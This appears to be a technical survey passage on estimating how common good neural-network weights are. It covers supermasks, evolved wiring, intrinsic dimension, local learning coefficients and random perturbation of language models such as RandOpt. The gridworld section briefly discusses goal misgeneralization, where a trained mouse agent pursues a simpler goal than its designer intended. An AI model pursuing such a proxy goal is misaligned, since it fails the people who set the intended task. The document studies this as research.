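Another method starts with a large random network and removes connections. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) did this with image classifiers in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, leaving every weight at its random starting value and training only the choice of which connections to keep. This choice is called a supermask.

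Their algorithm gives each connection a score and uses only the highest-scoring share of connections in each layer, for instance 30%. After each batch of images, it changes the score s of the connection from unit u to unit v:

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w.

Here L is the loss, I_v is the total input to v, Z_u is the output of u, w is the fixed weight and α is the step size. A connection's score rises if its signal would change the input to v in the direction that lowers the loss. The method therefore uses gradients to choose connections instead of adjusting weights. Unused connections also get updates, so they can return later.

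On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, a supermask that kept about 20.6 million of the 69 million random weights in Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy. ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights, scored the same, while Wide ResNet-50 with all its weights trained scored 78.1%. The random weights behind the 73.3% result had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, accuracy was 68%, so the random weights did not need to vary in size.

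A supermask fits one draw of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that their masks, unlike the networks of Gaier and Ha, are not agnostic to the weights. Their argument for why good masks exist also implies that these masks are weak evidence about hit rates. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork performs well with its random weights, and let S be the number of subnetworks. If the subnetworks were independent, they would all fail with probability (1 − q)^S, as with blind draws, which is close to zero once S is much larger than 1/q.

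Subnetworks overlap, so they are not independent, but the chance that at least one works is still at most S · q, where q is now an average over subnetworks. If random networks reliably contain a good mask, q must therefore be at least about 1/S. There are roughly 2^61,000,000 ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights. The supermask's success rules out only a rarity of more than about 61 million bits for the average subnetwork of that size, so it is compatible with good networks being extremely rare.

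A theorem supports the same conclusion. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), Pensia and colleagues proved that one can approximate any ReLU network by pruning a random network that is twice as deep and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's width and depth. Because the theorem covers any target network, a large enough random network can be pruned to approximate both good and bad policies.

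*Double-Scoring* (2026) presents a way to find good masks reliably, but it takes about as much computation as standard training.

### Evolved connections on robot tasks

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Connectivity for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks*, brought this kind of search to control tasks. Their networks consist of units that send brief pulses to one another, and every connection has the same strength. For each pair of units i and j, the search stores a probability ρ_ij that the connection exists. It draws N random wirings from these probabilities, runs each for one episode, and updates

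ρ_ij ← ρ_ij + (η/N) · Σ (θ_ij − ρ_ij) · R,

where θ_ij is 1 if a wiring includes the connection and 0 if not, R is that wiring's return and η sets the step size. Connections become more probable if wirings that include them tend to score higher. At the end, the network keeps every connection with a probability above 0.5.

This method is an evolution strategy that samples from a distribution over wirings instead of weights. It solved Hopper, Walker2d and the 17-joint Humanoid task, with scores comparable to those of conventional recurrent networks with evolved weights. Each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so choosing a connection also chooses its sign. The results extend those of Gaier and Ha to a harder robot, but because the search is adaptive, they don't show what fraction of random wirings would work.

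Other work on pruned policies starts from trained weights, so it is weaker evidence about random ones. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) learns masks for a policy with fixed, pretrained weights. *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) retrains the pruned networks and finds that larger starting networks do not lead to better pruned networks. Ramanujan and colleagues found the opposite for masks on untrained weights, as expected from the argument about the number of subnetworks.

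### Evolved neurons with random weights

A search can also leave both the weights and the wiring alone. Pedersen and Risi (2023), in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*, fixed the weights of fully connected networks at random values and evolved the neurons. In the simple version, each neuron multiplies its input by one adjustable number, adds another, and applies tanh. In the other version, each neuron also stores a number from one time step to the next, which gives it a small memory, and has six adjustable parameters:

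[output, new memory] = tanh( M · [input, old memory, 1] ),

where M is a 2 × 3 matrix. The table compares the scores of the best run of each kind with those of the same-sized network with evolved weights and with the networks of Gaier and Ha.

| What the search adjusted | Swing-up | Biped | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters per neuron | 892 | 239 | 820 |
| Six parameters per neuron | 916 | 295 | 822 |
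| All weights | 922 | 318 | 752 |
| Wiring, at the best shared weight | 723 | 261 | 608 |

Evolved neurons did nearly as well as evolved weights on swing-up and better on car racing. The comparison is rough because the largest networks had too many weights for the stronger of the two search algorithms, and Gaier and Ha used different inputs for car racing.

Multiplying a simple neuron's input by a number has the same effect as multiplying all its incoming weights by that number. Apart from the neurons in the input layer, the search therefore moves through a slice of the ordinary space of weights and biases. On swing-up the slice has 396 dimensions, compared with 9,089 for the whole network, and the random weights determine its position. At least one of three slices contained a policy that scored 892, so good policies do not seem to be confined to a few special directions. But each run of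 the search tested about 550,000 candidates, so good policies could still be very rare within the slice.

Pedersen and Risi also left the image filters at random values in the car racing task. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did the same with Atari networks and trained the later layers, which hold 72.5% of the parameters, with PPO. Some of these networks learned to play Breakout competently. This mildly supports the idea that random filters already supply useful features, which may have helped random search on Atari.

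*Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) describes an evolved network that keeps the same wiring and weights on every task. Changing the neurons' sensitivity and activation functions switches the network from one behaviour to another.

### The wiring of a fly

Biological evolution has also selected wirings, and *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) tested one without training it. The experiment simulated 172,433 neurons from a map of a fruit fly's nervous system. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses times a constant, 0.275 millivolts, with a positive or negative sign. The constant scales every weight, much like w, but connections with more synapses are stronger. Another group had already chosen the constant so that sugar signals would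 activate a feeding neuron.

In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles. A rewired network, in which each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners, reached 18%. The gap is strong evidence that performance depends on which neurons connect to each other, since the rewiring preserved much of the network's other structure. Estimating the fraction of wirings that work would require scoring many independent rewirings separately.

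A hand-written rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and computes the turn. The network supplies a number that determines how strongly the fly turns towards or away from the smell. In a simpler arena with three odour sources, the rewired fly reached 0.10 sources on average. When Minnick and colleagues fixed the network's number near its normal value, the average rose to 2.55. The fly's wiring therefore helped it find odours mostly by making it attracted to them.

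*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) also uses a fly's wiring to control a simulated body, but only after training the policy with imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Its success therefore does not show how much is due to the wiring and how much to the training.

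## Measuring the size of the set of good policies

Blind sampling can measure a hit rate of one in a million, but not one in 10¹⁰⁰. For larger networks, researchers must estimate the size of the set of good weights indirectly. They can take random slices through parameter space and see how large a slice must be before it contains a good policy. They can start from a trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. Or they can estimate how quickly the set shrinks as the required score rises.

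### Training inside a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote the D weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. Training starts at z = 0 and changes only z, so the weights can move in only d independent directions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger d, and defined the intrinsic dimension as the first d at which the score reached 90% of a normally trained network's.

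They used evolution strategies for the three control tasks in the table. The last two rows are image classifiers, for comparison.

| Task | Weights D | Intrinsic dimension | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Humanoid | 166,673 | 700 | 0.4% |
| Pong (Atari) | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| Digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |

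By this measure, walking is about as hard as recognizing digits, and memorizing random labels is far harder than either. Some humanoid runs reached the threshold with only 400 dimensions.

These figures are upper limits, because training can fail in a slice that does contain a good policy. They also depend on the training method. With DQN, Li and colleagues needed 25 dimensions for CartPole, which is nearly the same task as the inverted pendulum. DQN has to predict future rewards, which probably demands more of the network than choosing the right push.

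The number of dimensions needed also depends on the architecture. On digits, a small convolutional network needed 290 dimensions, and a fully connected version with the same number of hidden units needed 2,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 1,000 and 35,000. The convolutional network lost its advantage over ordinary fully connected networks on digits when the pixels were scrambled. These results indirectly support the idea that convolution helped random search on Atari, although they cover only classifiers.

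### Why a small slice can be enough

In three-dimensional space, a random line almost certainly misses another line but crosses a plane. More generally, two randomly placed flat sets of dimensions d and s meet in D-dimensional space only if d + s is at least D. So if slices begin to contain good policies at dimension d, the set of good policies behaves like one with D − d dimensions. For the humanoid, that is 165,973 of 166,673 dimensions.

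Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These are ten conditions, so a solution can move in 990 directions and still be a solution. Training in random slices succeeded once d reached 10. In simple cases like this, the intrinsic dimension is the number of conditions the weights must meet, however many weights there are.

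Enlarging the network added few conditions that a solution had to meet. Across 20 fully connected networks trained to classify digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every extra weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions. Li and colleagues caution that they estimated the dimension of this set and not its volume, so their result does not show that good weights become more common as networks grow.

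### A thin slab in a cube

Suppose that μ is uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, and that a policy is good whenever its first weight lies within a certain interval of width ε, whatever its other weights are. The good policies then form a slab that is thin in one direction and unlimited in all the others. A random line will almost certainly cross this slab somewhere, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the hit rate is ε, which could be a tenth or a billionth.

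With k such conditions on k different weights, the hit rate is ε^k. If ε is small, the intrinsic dimension is close to k. For k = 700, as on the humanoid, the rarity is about 2,300 bits if ε is a tenth and 14,000 bits if it is a millionth. Adding a million weights that have no effect would change neither figure, even though the good set would span a larger share of the dimensions.

A low intrinsic dimension can still greatly increase the hit rate. If all 166,673 weights had to fall within a tenth of their range, the rarity would be about 554,000 bits. But even 700 conditions are a lot for blind search, which found policies with a rarity of roughly 18 bits on Atari. To keep the rarity within 18 bits, each condition would have to admit about 98% of the sampled values, and conditions that loose would hardly show up as separate dimensions. If slabs are a reasonable model of good humanoid policies,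 blind search with this network therefore probably won't find any.

A set of good policies can also have both a high hit rate and a high intrinsic dimension. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the good set with probability one. The paper proves that every bounded set has the maximum value, D, under this definition, because a randomly shifted plane can always miss it. If the good set were a ball containing 99.9% of all draws from μ, its hit rate would be 99.9%, but its intrinsic dimension would still be D.

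For this reason, they suggest variants that allow a small chance of missing the good set. These variants also connect intrinsic dimension with the hit rate. They define a zero-dimensional plane as a single point drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its chance of landing in the good set is the hit rate for that μ. As d increases, this chance rises towards one. Blind search measures the chance at d = 0, while random slices show roughly how large d must be for it to approach one.

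### The starting point

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, measured this curve on image classifiers. For each d, they trained in several random slices and counted how often the network reached a given accuracy. The success rate rose sharply from 0 to 1 around a threshold dimension, and stricter accuracy targets had higher thresholds.

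Larsen and colleagues then trained all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting training to a random slice. For high accuracies, more initial steps lowered the threshold. The task and the set of good weights were the same, but the slice now passed through a point that was presumably closer to that set. They compare this to looking in a random direction in the night sky, where a viewer closer to the moon is more likely to see it.

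Their theory projects the good set onto a unit sphere around the starting point. The threshold is roughly

d* = D − w²,

where w is the Gaussian width of the projection, a measure of how far it extends in a typical random direction. For a good set shaped like an ellipsoid, their approximation implies that the threshold is at most about

Σ R² / (R² + r_i²).

R is the distance from the starting point to the centre of the ellipsoid, and r_i is the ellipsoid's radius along axis i. An axis adds nearly 1 to the sum if its radius is much smaller than R, and almost nothing if its radius is much larger.

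If the good humanoid policies formed a ball with a tenth of the search region's radius, as in the earlier example, and the search started at a distance equal to that region's radius from the ball's centre, a slice would need about 99% of all dimensions to hit the ball. The humanoid task needed 0.4%, so its good policies do not form one small, distant ball. They could fill a region that is very long in most directions, lie close to the usual starting weights, or form many separate regions.

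A slice chosen with information from training can be much smaller than a random one and still contain solutions. Larsen and colleagues built a slice from the main directions of a full training run's path, and 20 to 60 dimensions were enough to reach full accuracy. A small slice that contains solutions is therefore evidence about the size of the good set only if its directions are random.

### Measuring outward from one network

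To estimate how much of μ lies around a single trained network, Scherlis and Belrose measured how far they could move from it in random directions. They stopped when the outputs differed from the original by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Let r(u) be the distance to this boundary in direction u, and n the number of weights. The volume is then

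V = (A/n) · E[ r(u)ⁿ ], with u uniform over all directions,

where A is the surface area of the unit sphere in n dimensions. The formula assumes a star-shaped neighbourhood, meaning that a straight line from the trained network to any point in it never leaves it. Equally good networks beyond the boundary do not count.

The power n makes this average very hard to estimate. Suppose one direction in a million extends 1% further than the rest. For the smallest network in their experiments, which has 4,810 weights, those directions would contain about 600 trillion times as much volume as all the others combined, because 1.01⁴⁸¹⁰ is about 6 × 10²⁰. A sample of 100 directions would almost certainly miss them. The estimator is correct on average, but Scherlis and Belrose report that a typical estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small.

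They reduce the error by sampling more often from directions in which the outputs change slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from estimates of the curvature, some of which the popular training algorithm Adam already computes. Although the true volume is unknown, they can compare sampling schemes by the size of their estimates. A positive estimate that is correct on average exceeds the true value a thousandfold at most one time in a thousand, so larger estimates are usually better.

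To measure probability mass rather than volume, the method adds up the density of the initialization distribution along each direction instead of counting all distances equally.

The estimated neighbourhoods shrank as training went on, both for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights and for Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" classifier to fit its training images but do badly on certain other images. Its neighbourhood was larger than a normal classifier's for much of training, but became the smaller of the two as it began to overfit. This fits the hypothesis that networks which generalize well occupy more of parameter space, although two classifiers are little evidence.

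Scherlis and Belrose did not test control policies. Their method could work for such policies if the boundary were defined by a drop in average return instead of a change in outputs, but each distance measurement would then take many episodes. The probability mass around one good policy would be a lower bound on the hit rate, probably a very low one.

A good policy has many copies elsewhere in parameter space, because swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. The units in the Atari network's 512-unit layer alone can be ordered in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, and μ gives the neighbourhood of each copy the same mass. If these neighbourhoods do not overlap, counting them all reduces the rarity by almost 3,900 bits. That correction would be large for a small controller, but it is negligible beside the 1.2 billion bits estimated for Pythia.

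### How fast the set shrinks

Let G(θ) be the regret of a policy, the difference between the best possible expected return and its own. Take a policy θ* at a local minimum of G, and let V(c) be the mass of nearby weights whose regret is at most c higher. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ≈ C · c^λ,

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models in which many parameter settings can give the same behaviour.

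If the regret is x², where x is the distance of one weight from its best value, the values within tolerance c are those with |x| ≤ √c. Their mass is proportional to c^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If k weights each contribute a squared term, λ is k/2, and weights that have no effect add nothing to it. If the regret for one weight is x⁴ instead, λ is 1/4, because the regret is flatter near its minimum. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states that λ is half the number of parameters in regular models, which have no redundant parameters.

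Halving the tolerance divides V(c) by 2^λ, so each halving adds λ bits of rarity. But λ does not determine C, so a policy with a small λ can still have a tiny neighbourhood at any tolerance that matters in practice.

### Regret and complexity in a gridworld

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, applied the LLC to reinforcement learning. They consider an idealized learner that multiplies the prior density of each policy by exp(−nG), where n is the number of episodes seen and G is now an estimate from those episodes. Near an optimal policy, this factor leaves mainly policies with a regret below about 1/n, whose mass is roughly n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm, and adding the regret of the policy itself, gives

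F = nG + λ log n.

The learner favours regions with a low F. If one policy has a higher regret but a lower λ, the learner can prefer it while n is small. It switches to the better policy at about the n for which

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

To test whether ordinary training behaves similarly, Elliott and colleagues used an 11 × 11 gridworld in which a mouse looks for cheese. The return is at most 1 and is higher when the mouse reaches the cheese sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. They used REINFORCE, a basic gradient method, to train convolutional networks, which they describe as having roughly 200,000 weights. The table gives average LLC estimates for 25 networks, with standard deviations.

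| Phase of training | Behaviour | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 ± 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

Training stayed in one phase for a long time and then moved quickly to the next. At each transition, the regret fell and the LLC rose, as Elliott and colleagues had predicted. Even the highest average LLC is far below the roughly 100,000 that a regular model of this size would have.

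The formula shows how long a simple policy could last. The LLCs of the first two phases differ by about 98. If their regrets differed by 0.1, the idealized learner would switch after about 8,900 episodes. A regret difference of 0.01 would delay the switch to about 114,000 episodes.

The gridworld networks followed this pattern in one respect. When Elliott and colleagues raised the discount factor γ, which reduces the penalty for delay, the mouse lost less by wandering towards the corner. Their fitted formula implies that raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 delayed the move from phase 1 to phase 2 by about 1,000 training steps. In some settings, the networks skipped phase 2.

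A mouse whose training stops in phase 2 goes to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a simpler goal than its designer intended. They argue that training can produce a simple but worse policy because that policy takes up more of parameter space, and not only because training ended too early.

The proof covers less than the experiment. It requires that no episode can beat the best expected return from its starting position, which holds if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. For suboptimal policies like those of phases 1 and 2, it needs a further condition. The link between the idealized learner and gradient training is also unproven.

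The estimates may also differ considerably from the true exponents. Elliott and colleagues sampled weights near each trained network and multiplied the average increase in regret by a constant of 1,000. An LLC of 329 therefore means that the sampled policies lost about 0.33 in return on average, a third of the maximum, whereas the scaling law describes the limit of very small losses. The ranking of the phases is more believable than the exact values.

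In the second half of phase 3, the LLC fell slowly while the policy stayed nearly the same. So the same behaviour can have neighbourhoods of different sizes at different places in parameter space, and a local estimate at one place does not give the prior probability of the behaviour.

### Where the estimates agree and clash

The next table shows the results of all three methods for a simple case in which the regret is x₁² + … + x_k² and the other D − k weights have no effect.

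| Estimate | Result in the simple case | Main assumption | Policies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | k | Training finds a good policy if the slice contains one | Pendulum, CartPole, humanoid, Pong |
| Local volume | Mass that depends on μ and the tolerance | The sampled directions include those with most of the volume | None by Scherlis and Belrose |
| Local learning coefficient | k/2 | The tolerance is small enough for the scaling law | Gridworld |

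Here the intrinsic dimension is exactly twice the LLC. If the humanoid's regret had this form, its LLC would be about 350, close to the gridworld's 329. The rule fails for flatter valleys such as x⁴, which lower the LLC without reducing the number of conditions. Training the gridworld network in random slices would test the rule, which predicts an intrinsic dimension of about 660 for the final policy.

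Studies disagree most clearly about the exponent. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance on Pythia, the estimated mass shrank with an exponent of about n/2, as if all n weights mattered. They note that LLC studies find lower exponents, and suspect that their own use of KL divergence or a Gaussian prior explains the difference.

The sampling of directions could also explain the exponent of n/2. In the simple case, nearly every random direction involves at least one of the k weights that matter, so the distance to the boundary is proportional to √c. Raising this distance to the power D gives an exponent of D/2, even though the true exponent is k/2. The directions that would correct the estimate are too rare to appear in the sample. An exponent of n/2 is therefore weak evidence that Pythia has no flat directions.

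The methods also differ in how they depend on μ. Araya and colleagues prove that stretching or rotating parameter space leaves their intrinsic dimension unchanged. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the learning coefficient is likewise a geometric property of the solution set, if the prior density is positive there. But changing the scale of μ can change the hit rate enormously, so neither the intrinsic dimension nor the learning coefficient can determine it. Local volume does depend on μ, but it covers only one region.

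A small network would make it possible to check all three methods against a known answer. Oller and colleagues' eight-weight CartPole network would be a good candidate, because over 3% of random draws solve the task, so blind search can measure the whole set directly.

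## Random perturbations of pretrained language models

The blind searches described so far drew their weights from distributions centred on zero. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) centred theirs on the weights of pretrained language models, which have already learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They made thousands of copies, each with a small random change to the weights. When the model was large, many of the copies did better than the original on a given task.

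A language model is a policy in the sense used here because it observes the text so far and chooses the next token. An episode is one complete answer, and the return is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so the average return is the model's accuracy.

### Solution density

Let θ be the pretrained weights and s(θ) the model's accuracy on a task. Gan and Isola define the solution density at margin m as

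δ(m) = Pr[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where each entry of ε is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This is a hit rate whose sampling distribution is centred on θ. Its threshold depends on the base model's own score, so a higher density around one model than another does not mean that more of its copies reach a fixed accuracy.

Gan and Isola used σ = 0.005 on the Qwen2.5 models, which have from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The length of the perturbation grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the largest model moves eight times as far as the smallest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share of 500 perturbed models that matched or beat the base model rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

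A margin of zero is easy to meet, because a perturbation that changes some answers at random, helping as often as it hurts, will match or beat the base model slightly more than half the time. The figures of 60% and 64% are not far above that. The smallest model's results are more informative, because they show that noise of this size nearly always harmed it but did little harm to the largest model. Evidence of real improvement has to come from larger margins. Gan and Isola give the densities at those margins only as curves, which rise with model size at every margin they plot, including 5 percentage points.

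Gan and Isola also asked whether the same perturbations help on every task. They tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks, four in mathematics and one each in programming, story writing and chemistry. They ranked the perturbations on each task and computed the spectral discordance, which is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. The discordance rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbed copies of large models are specialists.

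Weaker damage could produce the same trend. In a small model, a bad perturbation probably lowers the scores on all tasks at once, which makes the rankings similar. Perturbations damage a large model less, so more of the variation in its scores comes from which answers happen to change, and this luck is unrelated across tasks. Retesting the perturbations on new questions would help separate luck from specialization, because a true specialist should keep its rank.

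### Three regimes in a small network

The effect of pretraining is easier to see in a small network that Gan and Isola built to continue curves. The network predicts the next value of a curve from the preceding ones, then uses its own predictions to predict later values. Gan and Isola drew 1,000 perturbations with σ = 0.002 around each of three versions of this network and looked for perturbed copies that correctly continued a straight line.

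- **Untrained.** The perturbations hardly changed the predictions. Larger noise produced more varied curves, but still no good continuations. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
- **Pretrained on varied signals,** including sine waves, lines and square waves. The perturbed copies continued the line in many of the shapes seen in training, and the best copies fitted it well. This is the thicket regime.
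- **Pretrained on lines only.** The base network was already almost perfect, so the perturbations had nothing to improve. This is the plateau regime.

The plateau shows how solution density, which is measured relative to the base model, differs from a hit rate with a fixed threshold. Nearly all perturbed copies of the network trained on lines presumably continue the line well, so good solutions are extremely common around it. But the density at any substantial margin is about zero, because no copy can do much better than the base. A low solution density can therefore mean either that good weights are rare or that the model already has them.

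### Guessing, selecting and voting

Gan and Isola turned these observations into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 noise vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and add each to the pretrained weights.
2. Have each of the 5,000 perturbed models answer the same 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 models with the highest scores.
4. Let all 50 answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

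The first three steps are blind random search around the pretrained weights. The guesses are independent, so they can all run at the same time. With 2,000 guesses on 200 processors, a model with 7 billion weights reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes. Using the result takes a lot of computation, however, because every new question needs 50 answers instead of one.

The table compares RandOpt with evolution strategies and two gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. All scores are percentages. The "best single" column gives the score of the best perturbed model on its own, as reported in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026). The last two columns use a vote of 50.

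| Task and model | Base | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Best single | RandOpt | Evolution strategies, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Countdown, OLMo 7B | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| Countdown, Llama 8B | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 10.7 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
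| GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 3B | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, OLMo 7B | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

RandOpt outscored PPO and GRPO in every row except the first. But it voted over 50 answers per question while they gave only one, which Gan and Isola acknowledge puts the other methods at a disadvantage. When evolution strategies also voted over 50 answers, they scored higher than RandOpt in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and task tested, and lower in 15.

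Gan and Isola describe the training compute as equal, but their settings and formulas suggest that it was only roughly matched. Evolution strategies used the same amount as RandOpt, and PPO used about half as much. GRPO used about 0.8 times as much as RandOpt if its batch size of 1,024 is measured in answers, and 6.6 times as much if it is measured in questions.

Most of RandOpt's gain came from the vote. Over 25 combinations of model and task, Zhang and colleagues report average scores of 41.9 for the base models, 43.5 for the best single perturbation and 56.3 for the vote of 50 perturbations. The difference was extreme for Llama on Countdown, where the best single perturbation scored no better than the base model but the vote reached 63.6%.

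A vote can achieve this without any expert members. Suppose that each member gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. A vote among 50 independent members is then right more than 95% of the time, because their errors are split among the ten wrong answers.

### The dispute over what the perturbations do

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026) that diverse answers, selection and voting are enough to explain RandOpt's gains, which they do not dispute. Running the original code on OLMo 7B, they got final accuracies within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks and 6.8 points higher on Countdown.

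They then perturbed less and less of the network. On Countdown, the base model scored 66.6%, and adding noise to all the weights, with voting, raised this to 90.8%. Perturbing just one component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of this gain.

Next they left the weights unchanged and perturbed only the logits, the scores that the model gives to every candidate for the next token before it picks the highest. Each member of the vote has its own list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, which it adds to the logits at every step of every answer. A member might always favour one word slightly over another. The selection and the vote work as in RandOpt.

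On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, OLMo 7B scored 63.3% without perturbations, 74.7% with full-weight noise and 81.3% with logit noise, using 1,000 guesses for each method. With 5,000 guesses, full-weight noise reached 80.7%, close to the score for logit noise with 1,000. The test had only 300 questions, so the size of the gap at 1,000 guesses is also uncertain.

Dufour and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison of logit noise and full-weight noise, using the original code and 5,000 guesses for each. The difference was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. The two methods therefore perform about equally well, which is enough to support the main argument that RandOpt's gains do not require changes inside the network.

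Ordinary sampling is an even simpler baseline. The unperturbed model answers each question 50 times, picking tokens at random according to their slightly sharpened probabilities, and the final answer is chosen by vote. With OLMo 7B on Countdown, Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% this way, compared with 91.8% for full-weight noise. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with the same model and task, and their claim that RandOpt beats voting relies partly on this much weaker baseline.

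Selection does help weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen 1.5B, voting over ordinary samples reached 24.9%, while full-weight noise reached 33.2%. Ordinary sampling uses new randomness for every answer, so there is nothing to select. A perturbation stays the same across questions, so one that scores well on the 200 training questions can also score well on new ones. Logit noise also stays the same across questions, and it reached 40.4%.

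These results weaken the case for experts in weight space, but they do not refute the density measurements, because solution density counts any perturbation that raises the score, whatever the mechanism. Adding fixed numbers to the logits is also equivalent to changing the output layer's biases, so logit noise is a random search in a small part of an extended parameter space.

The noise levels also differ. Dufour and colleagues show that small weight noise acts mostly through roughly linear shifts in the logits. A linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the approximation misses more than half of these changes. Dufour and colleagues also tested no language model above 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities in their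 32-billion-weight model.

Results on image tasks are mixed. RandOpt raised one model's accuracy from 56.6% to 69.0% on questions about pictures. But Dufour and colleagues found smaller gains when they perturbed an image-recognition network with 6.7 billion weights and fitted a new classifier to each copy. Worst-group accuracy rose by at most 1 point on two datasets whose test images differed from the training images. Perturbing only the classifier's outputs raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 6 points, mostly by correcting how often the classifier chose each class.

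### Luck in the selection

When thousands of perturbed models are ranked on only 200 questions, the best scores may be due to luck. Suppose that none of 5,000 perturbations changes a model's true accuracy, but each changes 10% of its answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.1/200), or 2.2 percentage points. Roughly 80 of the perturbed models will appear to gain 5 points or more, and the best will appear to gain about 8, so all of the top 50 could be there by luck.

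Real perturbations can come close to this. The best one that Dufour and colleagues found for OLMo 7B on Countdown gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on the test. On 200 held-out questions, the selected perturbations averaged 69.7%, unselected ones 69.4% and the base model 67.7%. Here, perturbing the weights helped slightly on average, but selection added almost nothing to the individual models. This fits a high density at small margins and does not suggest that selection found a few exceptional experts.

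Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) independently ran RandOpt with 1,000 guesses and kept only the best one (*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*). The table compares that guess's average gain over the base model on the questions used to select it with its gain on the test.

| Task and model | Gain on selection questions | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|
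| Countdown, Qwen 0.5B | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.2 |
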